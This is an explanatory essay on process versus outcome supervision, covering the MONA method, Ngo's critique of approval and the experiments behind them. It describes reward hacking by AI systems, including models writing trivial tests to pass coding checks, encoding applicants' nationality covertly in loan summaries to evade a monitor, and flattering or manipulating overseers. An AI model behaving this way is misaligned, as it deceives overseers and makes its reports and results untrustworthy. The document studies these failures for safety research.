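# Does rewarding approved steps bring outcome optimization back?

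## Rewarding steps and rewarding results

In process supervision, an overseer judges each step of an AI system's work during training. It is usually compared with outcome supervision, which scores only the final result. AI safety researchers became interested in judging steps because a system rewarded for its results may find ways to raise its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. The idea is that if training rewarded only the steps a competent person approves of, this kind of cheating would no longer earn reward.

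Critics doubt that rewarding approved steps keeps results from influencing the system. People approve of a step largely because they expect it to lead to good results, and developers tend to keep the training designs that produce them. So results may still shape the system's behaviour indirectly. Defenders answer that indirect influence through human judgement, despite the limits of that judgement, is still safer than rewarding results directly. Following the dispute requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually comes to favour the actions that earned more.

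### One task in the terms of reinforcement learning

Suppose a company asks an AI assistant to find a new caterer for the staff canteen. The assistant first drafts a questionnaire for the staff to fill in after a month of the new lunches. It then collects offers and recommends a caterer. At the end of that month, the company calculates a score between 0 and 1 that combines the staff's answers with the money saved.

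The *state* is the situation in which the assistant has to act: the emails, offers and drafts so far. An *action* is whatever it does next, such as submitting a questionnaire. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state. In modern systems, the policy is a neural network, which training adjusts. A *reward* is the number that the training setup records for an action, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over the whole task. Designers often discount rewards far in the future so that they count for less. The *value function* gives a policy's expected return from a given state onwards.

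The numbers in this example are invented. A demanding questionnaire covers taste, portions and choice, while a vague one covers little more than whether lunch arrived. A good caterer pleases the staff but saves no money, and the company's score is 0.6 with either questionnaire. The cheapest caterer serves bad food. It scores 0.3 with the demanding questionnaire, because the staff complain, and 0.9 with the vague one, which doesn't cover the quality of the food.

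The best score therefore goes to an assistant that writes a vague questionnaire and then hires the cheapest caterer, which the company does not want. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) define *reward hacking* as getting a high reward in a way that the designers would reject if they understood it. They call it *multi-step* when at least two steps were jointly necessary for the high return and none was sufficient alone. The canteen scheme fits this definition because the vague questionnaire gains nothing if the assistant then hires a good caterer, and the cheapest caterer scores badly on a demanding questionnaire. *Single-step* reward hacking happens within one action, as when a chatbot earns a good rating by agreeing with a user who is wrong.

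### Judging in hindsight and in foresight

Under outcome supervision, the company would train the assistant only on the canteen score. Under process supervision, it would have an *overseer* (a person, a team or another AI model) rate the questionnaire, then the choice of offers, then the recommendation. *Approval* here means the overseer's rating of a proposed step before anyone has seen its results.

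Many systems fall between these poles. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), by Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant called Elicit, describes a spectrum. At the outcome end, designers optimize a whole system against its final results. At the process end, they break the task into pieces that people understand and supervise the reasoning in each piece. One of Ought's examples is the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had no track record of similar telescopes to rely on, but they expected it to work because they understood its modules and its deployment plan.

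Ought illustrates the stakes with an AI advisor that makes business decisions about trades, product launches and hiring. Developers could train it on the business returns that followed earlier decisions, so that it learns to pick actions that look good in hindsight, much as DeepMind's MuZero learned to play Go and chess at expert level without human games to copy. Or they could train the advisor to imitate actions that look good to a human supervisor beforehand, after the supervisor has used AI tools to check them thoroughly.

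Ought also describes a mixed case, in which the advisor imitates actions that people chose in advance. When several actions look about equally good in foresight, a black-box model (one whose inner workings nobody can read) picks the one with the highest predicted long-term metrics. Every action has still passed a person's judgement, but the supervisor cannot inspect the reasons for the final choice. This hardly matters if the shortlist is five nearly identical hiring plans, but it does matter if the supervisor cannot tell a sound product launch from a reckless one and approves both, because the model's prediction then determines the choice between them.

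The choice between rewarding steps and rewarding results makes a measurable difference even in school arithmetic. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had a language model solve word problems in written steps. One version learned from whether its final answers were right. Another learned by imitating complete human solutions, which counts as process supervision because the human steps are the target. The two got almost the same share of answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. But when human raters checked the solutions that had reached the right answer, they found at least one faulty step in 19.8% of those from the answer-trained model and 11.4% of those from the imitator. These last two figures are rough because the raters disagreed a good deal. One solution, which the researchers chose because it was so bad, included the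 claim that there are two days in a day but still reached the correct number of face masks.

Arithmetic is also a favourable case for outcome supervision. A wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding right answers also rewards right steps to some extent. Uesato and colleagues expect the two kinds of reward to differ more in domains where bad behaviour raises the score, for instance where a system can manipulate its users into reporting that they are satisfied.

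### How far back the credit travels

The name "process supervision" has caused a fair amount of confusion. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wrote in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023) that it took him many hours and a 7,000-word comment thread to discover that he had misunderstood what Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, meant by it. The name is confusing partly because it covers two separate choices. Developers decide what the rating of a step measures and whether a step gets credit for rewards that arrive later.

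A score for each step does not necessarily measure the quality of that step. Uesato and colleagues trained *reward models*, which learn to predict ratings so that people need not rate everything by hand. One of them scored each step of a solution but had learned only from whether final answers were right. Its score estimated the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, so it was effectively a value function. For their process-based reward model, human annotators instead marked the first step that contained a major mistake.

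The matter of credit takes a little mathematics. Write s for the current state, a for an action, r(s, a) for the reward that the action earns at once, and s′ for the state that follows. Ordinary reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards the action that maximizes

r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

where V is the value function and E stands for an average over the ways things may turn out. Since V(s′) contains the rewards of all later steps, a reward at the end of the task flows back to the beginning. *Myopic optimization* drops the second term and updates each action only on r(s, a). A purely myopic canteen assistant would be of little use, though. If it earned 0.2 for handing in any complete questionnaire, it would learn to hand in any complete questionnaire.

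Farquhar and colleagues therefore put the foresight into the reward. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval or MONA, pushes the policy towards the action that maximizes

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's forecast of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. This use of approval goes back to Paul Christiano's proposal for "approval-directed" agents. In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call the overseer's contribution "foresight-via-reward" and the value function's contribution "foresight-via-optimization". A MONA system has only foresight-via-reward.

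In the canteen example, suppose the overseer finds both questionnaires acceptable but thinks the demanding one is slightly more useful. Suppose also that the company's final score is the only later reward. The table uses the same ratings for both objectives, so r(s, a) in ordinary training equals r_I + r_A.

| First step | r_I | r_A | Expected later score | Total under ordinary training | Total under MONA |
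|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding questionnaire | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Vague questionnaire | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

Ordinary training favours the vague questionnaire, while MONA favours the demanding one. MONA does so even if the overseer doesn't recognise the scheme, as long as the vague questionnaire looks a little worse to the overseer.

The 0.9 in the table depends on what the assistant does later. Early in training, when the assistant still recommends good caterers, a vague questionnaire leads to a score of only 0.6, for a total of 1.3, and both methods favor the demanding one. Eventually, though, the assistant tries recommending the cheapest caterer after a vague questionnaire and gets 0.9. From then on, the value function assigns the vague questionnaire a higher value, and ordinary training reinforces the two steps together. MONA doesn't use the second step's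 score to train the first step, so this discovery can't reinforce the vague questionnaire.

Rating each step does not by itself prevent a system from optimizing for results. Farquhar and colleagues raise this objection to much of what is called process supervision. They argue that if later rewards still flow back to earlier steps, the system learns a process that looks good and also achieves a high score at the end. To isolate this effect in their experiments, they gave ordinary training and MONA identical ratings, so the methods differed only in whether later rewards reached earlier steps.

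The problem remains even if the company abolishes the final score and keeps only the overseer's ratings. Suppose the assistant flatters the overseer early on, and the overseer rates more generously afterwards. If approval of later steps also counts towards the reward for earlier ones, the flattery is rewarded for all the generous ratings that follow. Uesato and colleagues argue that a system avoids this incentive when each action is rewarded only on a judgement of that action, because changes in what users later prefer then don't affect the reward for the action that caused them. One of their training methods works this way. At each point in a solution, the model proposes 96 possible next steps, the process-based reward model selects the best, and the solution continues from there, so each step is its own episode.

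MONA still allows some results to be rewarded. The immediate reward r_I can be the ordinary reward of the task. If the canteen score arrives as the reward for recommending a caterer, it will shape the recommendation, but it cannot shape the earlier questionnaire. With a demanding questionnaire already in place, the good caterer scores 0.6 and the cheapest 0.3, so even a recommendation chosen to maximize the score is the one the company would want.

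### What the safety claim requires

The safety case for process supervision starts from the claim that a system has no reason to game a measure of results if it earns no reward for results. Ought says that if developers do not need to look at outcomes, they avoid the risk that a system will game their outcome measures. A measure of results can only record that things seem good, and Ought was concerned that, when the stakes are large, a sufficiently capable system might find it easier to corrupt sensors or institutions than to make things good.

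Farquhar and colleagues claim less for MONA, only that it removes the training incentive for hacks spread over several steps. The canteen assistant can still earn a high rating with a single questionnaire that merely looks excellent. A system may also finish training with goals of its own that lead it to plan hacks no reward encouraged. David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, told the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2025) that the aim is to have systems pursue only strategies that humans can understand and oversee.

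All of this assumes that the results of earlier steps do not affect the reward for those steps by some other path. One of two possible paths is the overseer's forecast. An overseer who has seen several vague questionnaires end in high canteen scores may begin to rate vague questionnaires highly, and r_A then includes the information about outcomes that V(s′) used to provide. Uesato and colleagues observed that a person who evaluates reasoning steps might judge them directly or defer to an evaluation of where they led. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces one of the MONA experiments, examines the extreme case, in which approval depends so heavily on achieved outcomes that MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning again.

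The other path is selection by developers. The canteen company might try five sets of instructions for its overseer, train an assistant with each, and keep the assistant with the best canteen score. No questionnaire in any of the five training runs would earn reward for the score that followed it, but the company would still choose its assistant by score. Ought also expected strong pressure to optimize systems for overall metrics. Milder forms of such selection are routine in research. Uesato and colleagues ran five rounds of training for each of their reinforcement learning methods, including the one built on step ratings, and kept the round with the fewest wrong final answers. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) recommended rewarding each correct step partly because the method did better "even when judged by outcomes".

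## The view that approval is outcome optimization in another form

Some critics conclude that approval is outcome optimization in another form, with predictions in place of measurements. Rating a questionnaire involves predicting what it will lead to, so the canteen score can affect training through the overseer's predictions even if the overseer never sees it. The more accurate those predictions are, the more closely the ratings match the actual results.

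Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made this case in a 2020 essay that Farquhar and colleagues cite among the doubts about myopic optimization. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an overseer can give an assistant's email a reward of 0, wait for the reply and reward the assistant then, and training passes the credit back to the email. In myopic training, the overseer has to judge the email at once. Ngo expects overseers to do this by predicting what the email will lead to and rating how good that would be, which amounts to working out a value function in their heads. He sees little point in this, because the overseer takes on the hard work of prediction and the system ends up with much the same incentives.

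Unwanted incentives also carry over from outcome rewards to approval. A system that earns a point for every berry it collects has an incentive to acquire land, tools and money, since all of these help it collect berries. If an overseer instead approves of each action to the extent that it will lead to more berries, buying up the neighbours' land gets a high rating because it still helps the system collect berries. The overseer could refuse to approve of land grabs, but a designer could also subtract points for them, and Ngo sees no difference as long as both notice land grabs equally well.

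### What a perfect forecast does

The argument has a precise version, and Farquhar and colleagues prove it themselves. Let V\*(s) be the highest return that any policy can expect from state s onwards, counting only the task's ordinary reward r_I. An optimal policy achieves this return in every state. Suppose the overseer knows V\* and rates each action by the value of the state it leads to:

r_A(s, a) = E[V\*(s′)]

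MONA then picks, in each state, the action with the highest

r_I(s, a) + E[V\*(s′)]

It is easiest to see where this leads by starting at the end. At the last step there are no later rewards, so r_A is zero and MONA picks the action with the highest r_I, which is the best anyone can do. At the step before, the sum consists of the reward for the action and the best return to be had afterwards. The system will in fact obtain that return, because its last step is optimal, so the action with the highest sum is also the action with the highest expected return. The same reasoning works for the step before that, and so on back to the first. Textbooks condense it into the Bellman equation:

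V\*(s) = max over a of { r_I(s, a) + E[V\*(s′)] }

Choosing the action that attains this maximum is a *Bellman update*, and with these ratings MONA does exactly that.

In the canteen example, V\* is 0.6 after a demanding questionnaire and 0.9 after a vague one. Handing in either earns 0.2, so the totals are 0.8 and 1.1. An overseer who forecasts the canteen score perfectly and rates by it therefore approves of the vague questionnaire, which is the first half of the scheme. The assistant learns the second half from the score itself. The resulting policy is the one that ordinary training would find, even though training never passed credit from one step to another.

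According to the theorem, a myopic system can reach the best possible return on any task if the approval is good enough. Farquhar and colleagues present this as good news about what MONA can achieve. A critic can read it as a warning, since the theorem is about measured return, and the measurement may be flawed.

### Improving on an expert

No overseer knows V\*, but an overseer may have a fair idea of how well an expert would do. Let V_π(s) be the expected return if an expert with policy π carried on from state s, and let the overseer's approval be E[V_π(s′)]. MONA now picks the action with the highest

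Q_π(s, a) = r_I(s, a) + E[V_π(s′)]

This *Q-function* gives the return from taking action a once and leaving the rest of the task to the expert. The expert's action is among the options, so the best option is worth at least V_π(s). The system picks an action at least as good as the expert's in every state, and replacing the expert's actions with these never lowers the expected return. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the trained system does at least as well as the expert from every state, as measured by the task's reward. They describe imitation of the expert as a "0-step" improvement and MONA as a one-step improvement, while ordinary reinforcement learning optimizes over the whole task.

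One step of improvement may not be enough to reach a hack. If the expert always recommends the good caterer, both questionnaires are worth 0.6, and a tiny bonus for thoroughness makes the assistant choose the demanding one. But suppose the assistant has already learned to hire the cheapest caterer after a vague questionnaire. If the overseer now updates the forecasts to fit the assistant instead of the expert, a vague questionnaire is worth 0.9, and the assistant writes one in the next round of training.

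*Policy iteration*, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, alternates in this way between estimating a policy's value and improving the policy. In a task with finitely many states and actions, it ends at an optimal policy. An overseer who kept updating the forecasts as the system's abilities grew would therefore reach outcome optimization in stages, even though each round of training was myopic.

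### When the forecasts cancel out

Ratings can also lead back to outcomes when the forecasts behind them are poor. The reason lies in *potential-based reward shaping*, a technique that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. Designers use it to give a system frequent hints without changing which policy is best. They assign every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and add Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. (With a discount factor γ, they add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).) Over a task of three steps, the additions come to

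[Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + [Φ(s₄) − Φ(s₃)] = Φ(s₄) − Φ(s₁)

When the hints are added up over a task, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel. All policies start from the same state, and designers set the potential of a finished task to zero. The hints therefore shift every policy's return by the same amount and don't change which policy is best.

An overseer's estimate of how promising each state is can serve as Φ. The amount added to each step's reward is then the progress the overseer thinks the step made, which is close to what r_A measures. If training sums rewards and ratings over the whole task, even bad estimates cancel out, and the best policy is still the one with the highest measured return.

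Myopic optimization prevents the cancellation because it trains each action only on that action's own term. The overseer's mistakes therefore stay in the ratings, so the system learns to act on them. If Φ equals V\*, the step that looks best to the overseer also maximizes the return, but no other estimate guarantees this.

Ngo's essay contains an equation that works in the opposite direction. Take any approval function M(s, a), however the overseer arrived at it, and define a reward

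R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max over a′ of M(s′, a′)

Adding the discounted value of the best next action cancels the second term and leaves M(s, a). This makes M the optimal Q-function for R, so ordinary training on R and myopic training on M have the same best policy. Suppose the overseer rates the two questionnaires 0.8 and 0.7, and the best rating at the following step is 0.6 either way. Without discounting, the converted rewards are 0.2 and 0.1, so the demanding questionnaire still scores higher.

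The equation is too general to settle the dispute, as one of the replies to Ngo pointed out. Someone could fill M with random numbers and the formula would still produce a reward function, but nobody would expect a system with random ratings to pursue any particular result. R also depends on the action, so it need not describe a recognisable outcome. The equation does show that a short horizon alone cannot prevent outcome-seeking, because a myopic system can have the same best policy as a far-sighted one. Whether that policy is worrying depends on how the overseer arrives at the ratings.

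### Where step ratings come from

Some evidence suggests that people's ratings contain forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues cite three earlier studies of human feedback to learning systems. MacGlashan and colleagues found in 2017 that this feedback often contains foresight. Knox and colleagues showed in 2024 that it can be modeled by an *advantage function*, Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s), which measures how much better an action is than what the policy would otherwise achieve. Knox and Stone had already used human feedback for myopic optimization in 2012. These studies support the claim that people rate steps partly by where they lead. Because none of them focused on reward hacking, they don't support the further claim that people foresee what a scheme they don't understand would gain.

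Developers also make step ratings directly from outcomes, because human annotation is expensive. *AutoPSV* (2024) starts with a verifier that scores a partial solution by its chance of reaching the right answer, as the outcome-trained reward model of Uesato and colleagues does. The method then calculates the relative change in score at each step, so a drop from 0.8 to 0.4 is a change of −50%. It labels the first step whose drop passes a set threshold as an error. Developers can train on these labels as they would on a human annotator's, but the information in them comes from final answers. Farquhar and colleagues rule out several automatic methods of this general kind as sources of approval for MONA, because the feedback depends on what happened after the step.

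Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, studied how far outcome data can replace step ratings. They assume that every step has a true reward and that the outcome score is the sum of these rewards. A learner who sees only the totals can then infer how the steps compare. Suppose two drafts lead to the same situation, where two follow-ups are possible. The first draft scores 0.4 with one follow-up and 0.6 with the other, and the second draft scores 0.7 and 0.9. The better follow-up is therefore worth 0.2 more than the other, and the better draft 0.3 more, although nobody rated a step. To make such inferences, they use least-squares regression to find step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals.

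With n recorded attempts of H steps each, the error in the return they predict for a new policy is at most of the order of

H^(3/2) · √( C · log(K/δ) / n )

K is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the chance of failure the learner accepts. C measures how well the data cover the new policy. It is the largest factor by which the new policy takes some action in some state more often than the policy that produced the data.

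Surprisingly, C is measured over single actions, although learning from totals might seem to require data on whole sequences of actions, a far harder condition to meet. Suppose the data come from choosing at random between two actions at each of 20 steps. A policy that always follows one sequence produces it 2²⁰ (about a million) times as often as it appears in the data. But if the states carry no information about earlier choices, the policy takes each single action only twice as often as the data do. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the length of the task.

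This result is less useful for language models. When a model writes word by word, the state is all the text so far, so it records every earlier choice. Jia and colleagues note that the two kinds of coverage then become essentially the same. Their guarantee also requires data collected in advance, and they leave to future work the case where a system gathers data as it learns.

A second theorem covers step rewards based on forecasts. If a system is trained to maximize the sum of a policy π's advantage function over the task, its best policy is the one with the highest outcome score, even if π is a bad policy. The forecasts cancel as they do in reward shaping, because an action's advantage is its reward plus the expected change in V_π, the value function of π. Developers who rate steps by how much they improve a mediocre model's chances, and who also credit earlier steps for later ratings,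 are therefore still optimizing for outcomes.

Q-functions are less reliable as step rewards. Suppose one caterer offers a discount worth 0.6 at the first step and another offers a saving of 0.5 at the second step. The first caterer is the better deal, but the Q-function counts the later saving at both steps, so its values add up to 0.6 for the first caterer and 1.0 for the second. Jia and colleagues prove that in some tasks this kind of mistake lowers the score by at least a third of the maximum. MONA avoids the double counting because it compares Q-values within a step and never adds them across steps.

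All these results assume that the outcome score is the true reward. Jia and colleagues compare learning from step rewards with learning from totals, when both carry the same information. If the canteen score is flawed, a system trained either way will hire the same bad caterer. The theorems support the critics when ratings are parts or forecasts of the outcome score, but they do not cover an overseer whose ratings differ from the score because the overseer wants something else.

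### Can the overseer foresee too much?

Defenders of myopic training hope that the overseer will give no credit for manipulation, even where the measured reward would. Ngo doubts that an overseer could do this and still train a very capable system. In his example, a system writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time, and the developers assume that no single paragraph can manipulate anyone. The system plans a novel with pro-AI propaganda spread over many paragraphs. To rate the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the novel, and the propaganda in the predicted text influences the overseer. The overseer therefore rates the first paragraph slightly higher, and training reinforces the planning behind it. The overseer can't simply ignore the propaganda, because it may be part of what would make the book sell.

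Ngo thinks it unlikely that the overseer's predictions could be precise enough for engineering and still be too vague to reproduce the propaganda. To supervise the building of a rocket, for example, the overseer has to approve of making a particular kind of bolt months before anyone fits it, which requires foreseeing the design in detail.

This argument rests on plausibility and has no experimental support. Ought's example of the James Webb Space Telescope suggests one solution. The telescope's engineers did not have to guess at a hidden plan. A system that explained its rocket before making the bolts would put its overseer in a similar position, although the explanation could mislead. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a system trained with MONA still has an incentive to influence whoever provides the approval.

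Ngo grants that myopic training makes a difference in one case, when a system can raise its own reward at certain moments, say by overwriting a number in the training code. Ordinary training teaches the system to seek out those moments, but myopic training should not. He expects this to matter little in practice. A system is unlikely to find such a trick by chance, and one that searched for it would already have the wrong intentions, which he doesn't expect myopic training to prevent.

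The defenders' main reply to the essay was that small errors in approval are less dangerous than small errors in a reward function. A small error in a reward function can make a catastrophic strategy score highest. With approval, they argued, someone would have to approve of the steps that lead to the catastrophe. Ngo countered that the approvals are not independent, since one mistaken belief about where a plan leads can raise the ratings of all its steps.

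The two sides eventually came to largely agree that their dispute was over whether people can rate actions other than by estimating their consequences. Defenders of approval pointed to habits and rules of thumb. Most people reject killing one person to give the organs to five others, probably without adding up the consequences first. If an overseer rates steps partly by such rules, the approval includes information that no measurement of outcomes contains.

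### Three plans and four ways of rating them

Suppose a delivery company asks an AI system to reduce delays, and the system could propose any of three plans. Plan A adds vans on the busiest routes, which everyone understands. Plan B reorganises the routes in a way that would reduce delays but that no dispatcher can follow. Plan C changes the software in the parcel scanners so that late parcels count as punctual. The overseer doesn't see what the scanner update is for and expects little from it.

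| Plan | Measured result | True worth | Human forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: more vans | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B: opaque new routes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| C: altered scanners | 1.0 | 0 | 0.3 |

Outcome training selects plan C, which has the highest measured result. An overseer who approves plans by perfectly forecasting the measured result also picks C. An overseer who relies on the human forecast picks plan A, so the company avoids the altered scanners but misses the better routes. Only an overseer who perfectly forecasts true worth would pick plan B.

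Plan B resembles Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder to top players but later turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that such a move would be difficult or impossible to achieve with MONA, because the foresight behind it surprised humans. Giving up such moves in Go would bring no benefit in return, since the rules define winning exactly and the measured result is therefore the true one.

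Plan C can return if the overseer hands the forecast to someone more capable. Farquhar and colleagues discuss an overseer who uses a prediction market, where traders bet on a system's reward. In one of their test tasks, an AI system has to summarise a loan application without giving the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicts the right answer. If the system hides the nationality in its summary, traders may notice, expect a high reward and bid the price up without mentioning the problem. The overseer would then approve of the hack without understanding it.

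In the delivery example, even a partly accurate forecast of the measured result can lead the company to choose altered scanners. Suppose the forecast lies a fraction w of the way from the human column to the measured column. Plan A stays at 0.7, while B rises to 0.4 + 0.5w and C to 0.3 + 0.7w. C overtakes A once w exceeds 4/7, or about 0.57. B overtakes A only above 0.6, when C is already ahead of both. As w rises, the company therefore switches from more vans (A) to altered scanners (C) without ever choosing better routes (B). With other numbers B might rank first for some values of w, but C always ranks first once forecasts of the flawed measurement are accurate enough.

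Myopic training is therefore equivalent to outcome optimization only if the forecaster who rates the system's steps can predict what they will lead to, even when people can't understand the plan, and rates them by the measured reward. A market that pays its traders according to the scanner data would meet both conditions if the traders could predict well enough. A manager who can't follow the new routes, and who would be appalled to learn about the scanners, meets neither condition.

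## The view that the overseer's foresight limits what can be rewarded

Defenders of approval-based training argue that overseers can't reward a plan for the way it works if they can't follow it. They agree that overseers approve of steps because they expect good results, but that expectation has to come from the overseer's own understanding. If an AI system planning deliveries finds a strategy that scores well because it alters the parcel scanners, and the delivery manager can't see this, the alteration adds nothing to the manager's rating. Training then gives the strategy no advantage over a plan that makes sense to the manager.

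### Approving of actions

In a 2014 essay, Christiano described approval-directed agents using the example of a person, Hugh, who oversees a system, Arthur. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed system instead takes whatever action best serves an objective of its own. Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an online copy of the essay, opens with the worry that if goal-directed machines are as smart as people, their goals could shape the future as much as human goals do.

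Hugh only has to judge the proposal in front of him, which is easier than judging outcomes directly. Christiano thought judging outcomes would require an extremely intelligent overseer who could in principle evaluate the entire future of the universe. Christiano expected that in most situations approval would bring the same benefits as a goal while being easier to define and more robust to errors.

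Hugh's ratings may still depend on his forecasts. If Arthur works for the canteen company, Hugh may rate the demanding questionnaire highly because he expects it to reveal bad food. But Arthur doesn't separately aim for any particular canteen score. If Arthur knows something about the future that Hugh would never work out, even after long thought, that knowledge doesn't affect what Arthur does. Hugh only needs to be somewhat more capable than Arthur, so developers could start with a person and a weak system and strengthen both together.

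### Audits before anything happens

Karnofsky's process-based supervision turns this idea into a training procedure. In Byrnes's reconstruction, the system alternates between thinking and acting. Suppose developers ask it to find a way to make cheaper lidar, the laser sensors that some cars use to measure distances. The system first thinks in isolation, where it can read a stored copy of the internet but can't send anything out. It then proposes an action it can't take in isolation, such as emailing a supplier. A person or a simple script carries out the action, and the system goes back to thinking.

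In a small share of cases, the developers stop the process before anyone carries out the proposal. An auditor rates how sensible the proposal looks, perhaps by comparing it with others the system might have made. Training uses the rating to adjust only what the system did since the previous step ended. No rating depends on the results of a real-world action, and training doesn't pass credit back through such an action to earlier steps.

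The developers don't have to understand the system's thinking, although Byrnes at first assumed they had to. The system may brainstorm for five hours in a way nobody can follow, as long as it stays isolated and then submits a proposal.

Byrnes sees the procedure as an answer to one danger. A system might occasionally acquire a little more money or influence than its task calls for and do better at the task as a result. If nobody notices, outcome training reinforces this behaviour, and the system gradually does it more boldly and skilfully. With audits, the extra money or influence can't improve the system's rating, because the auditor gives the rating before the system has acquired either. Byrnes accepts that this solves the problem, but the procedure isn't meant to stop a system that behaves well throughout training and later acts on a goal it has picked up along the way.

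The resulting incentives are stranger than those of an employee who doesn't care about a project, because that employee still has to read the replies to his emails and face his boss next week. Byrnes compares the audited system to someone who believes, every time they write an email, that the world will end just before the email is sent and that the boss will then judge the draft. The email's consequences matter to this person only if the boss might anticipate them.

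### Which states the system gains by controlling

Byrnes added a note in 2025 that the idea is now also called MONA. Farquhar and colleagues formalize the argument with a *causal influence diagram*. It shows a decision, the things the decision may affect and the rewards that count towards it, with an arrow wherever one directly influences another. A system has a *control incentive* over something if it could get more reward by controlling that thing directly. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in diagrams with a single decision, a control incentive over X is possible exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to a reward that counts.

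In the canteen example, let a₁ be the assistant's choice of questionnaire and s₁ the situation once it has handed the questionnaire in. Let s₂ be the situation after it has recommended a caterer, and r₂ the canteen score. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, r₂ counts towards the choice of questionnaire, and the diagram contains the path

a₁ → s₁ → s₂ → r₂

The assistant therefore has a control incentive over everything on the path, including the caterer and the score. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count towards the questionnaire, so the relevant paths are

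a₁ → s₁ → r_I and a₁ → s₁ → r_A

The questionnaire still affects the score, and the arrows from s₁ to r₂ are still there, but r₂ no longer counts towards the reward for a₁.

Theorem 3.1 in the MONA paper generalises this to a task with T steps. When a system trained with ordinary reinforcement learning takes its action at step i, it has a control incentive over every state and reward from step i to step T. A MONA system has a control incentive only over the state its action brings about and the two rewards for that action. The proof is by checking the paths.

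Because of the path to r_A, a MONA system can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step, for instance by padding the questionnaire with impressive but irrelevant statistics. No such path leads to later ratings, so flattery that takes effect only next week is not rewarded.

In the diagram, an overseer's forecast of the canteen score depends on the questionnaire and on what the overseer already believes, and no arrow leads from r₂ back to r_A. This is one reply to the objection that a forecast is just an outcome in another form. If the overseer waited a month and rated the questionnaire after seeing the score, the diagram would need that arrow, and the incentive to control the later states would return. In one of their own experiments, Farquhar and colleagues found that hacking came back when they based approval on letting another model finish the task. The theorem therefore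 applies only when approval is independent of the results.

### A system that writes its own tests

Farquhar and colleagues tried MONA on three artificial tasks, each with a built-in opportunity for a multi-step hack. In the coding task, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved small Python problems. It first wrote ten tests, each with an input and the correct output, and then a program.

An unchanging copy of the model rated the tests. A test scored 1 if its input was valid and its output correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 otherwise. The program's reward was the share of the tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The rater's instructions didn't mention whether the tests covered the whole problem, so the system could write ten correct but trivial tests. Lindner described such a case to Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP. If the problem is to count something in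 a list, the system can test only the empty list and then write a program that always returns 0.

Gemini already solved such problems well, so training had little to improve. The researchers therefore told the model that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. They believe this subtly affected how it learned. They measured real performance with better tests that were not used in training.

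The model was trained ten times with each method, using different random seeds. Ordinary training achieved a higher measured return than MONA but produced worse programs, which did badly on the held-out tests. The model tried trivial tests under both methods, but only ordinary training reinforced them. The paper shows these results as curves without final averages, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size.

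Filan asked why MONA didn't learn trivial tests too, since a correct but trivial test gets full marks for correctness. Lindner answered that MONA at least doesn't push the system towards trivial tests, and that the model didn't tend to write them at the start. He also suspected that the rater scored more comprehensive tests slightly higher, despite its instructions. The team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone.

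This affects how far the result carries over to other tasks. As Filan pointed out, if an overseer rated the preparations for a hack as highly as normal work, a lot would depend on what the system happened to try first. Lindner expects overseers to find such preparations strange and rate them somewhat lower, even if they don't see what the preparations are for. The experiment fits this expectation but doesn't test it on human overseers.

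### Loan decisions

In the loan task, where summaries must leave out the applicant's nationality, the model made each decision from its own summary without seeing the application again. The researchers invented the applicants. They labelled an application as acceptable if income exceeded expenses, reversed the labels of a random 30%, and then assigned nationalities to match the labels. Cash flow therefore predicted the label 70% of the time, and nationality 100% of the time. A decision that matched the label earned 1 and any other decision −1, so a system that ignored nationality could average at most

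0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

A monitor, again a language model, deducted up to 1 point if a summary mentioned nationality or hinted at it.

Over five seeds, MONA came close to 0.4, the maximum that should be possible without using nationality. Ordinary training exceeded it, although the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 under both methods. The ordinarily trained system had learned to write summaries that conveyed the nationality without mentioning it. To confirm this, the nationality on each application was changed while everything else, including the label, stayed the same. The ordinarily trained system's score fell sharply, while MONA's stayed about the same.

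In another experiment, a model that didn't learn made the decisions, to test whether the hack needed both steps. Early in training, the ordinarily trained system used a hack that needed little coordination between the summary and the decision. Later it found a better one that did need coordination.

In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, which rewarded the system for mentioning nationality. The ordinarily trained system still didn't mention it openly and conveyed it covertly instead, probably because the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The monitor's ratings evidently had little influence on the outcome. The loan task is therefore a good test of cutting off credit from later steps, but a weak test of whether an overseer's foresight guides a system well.

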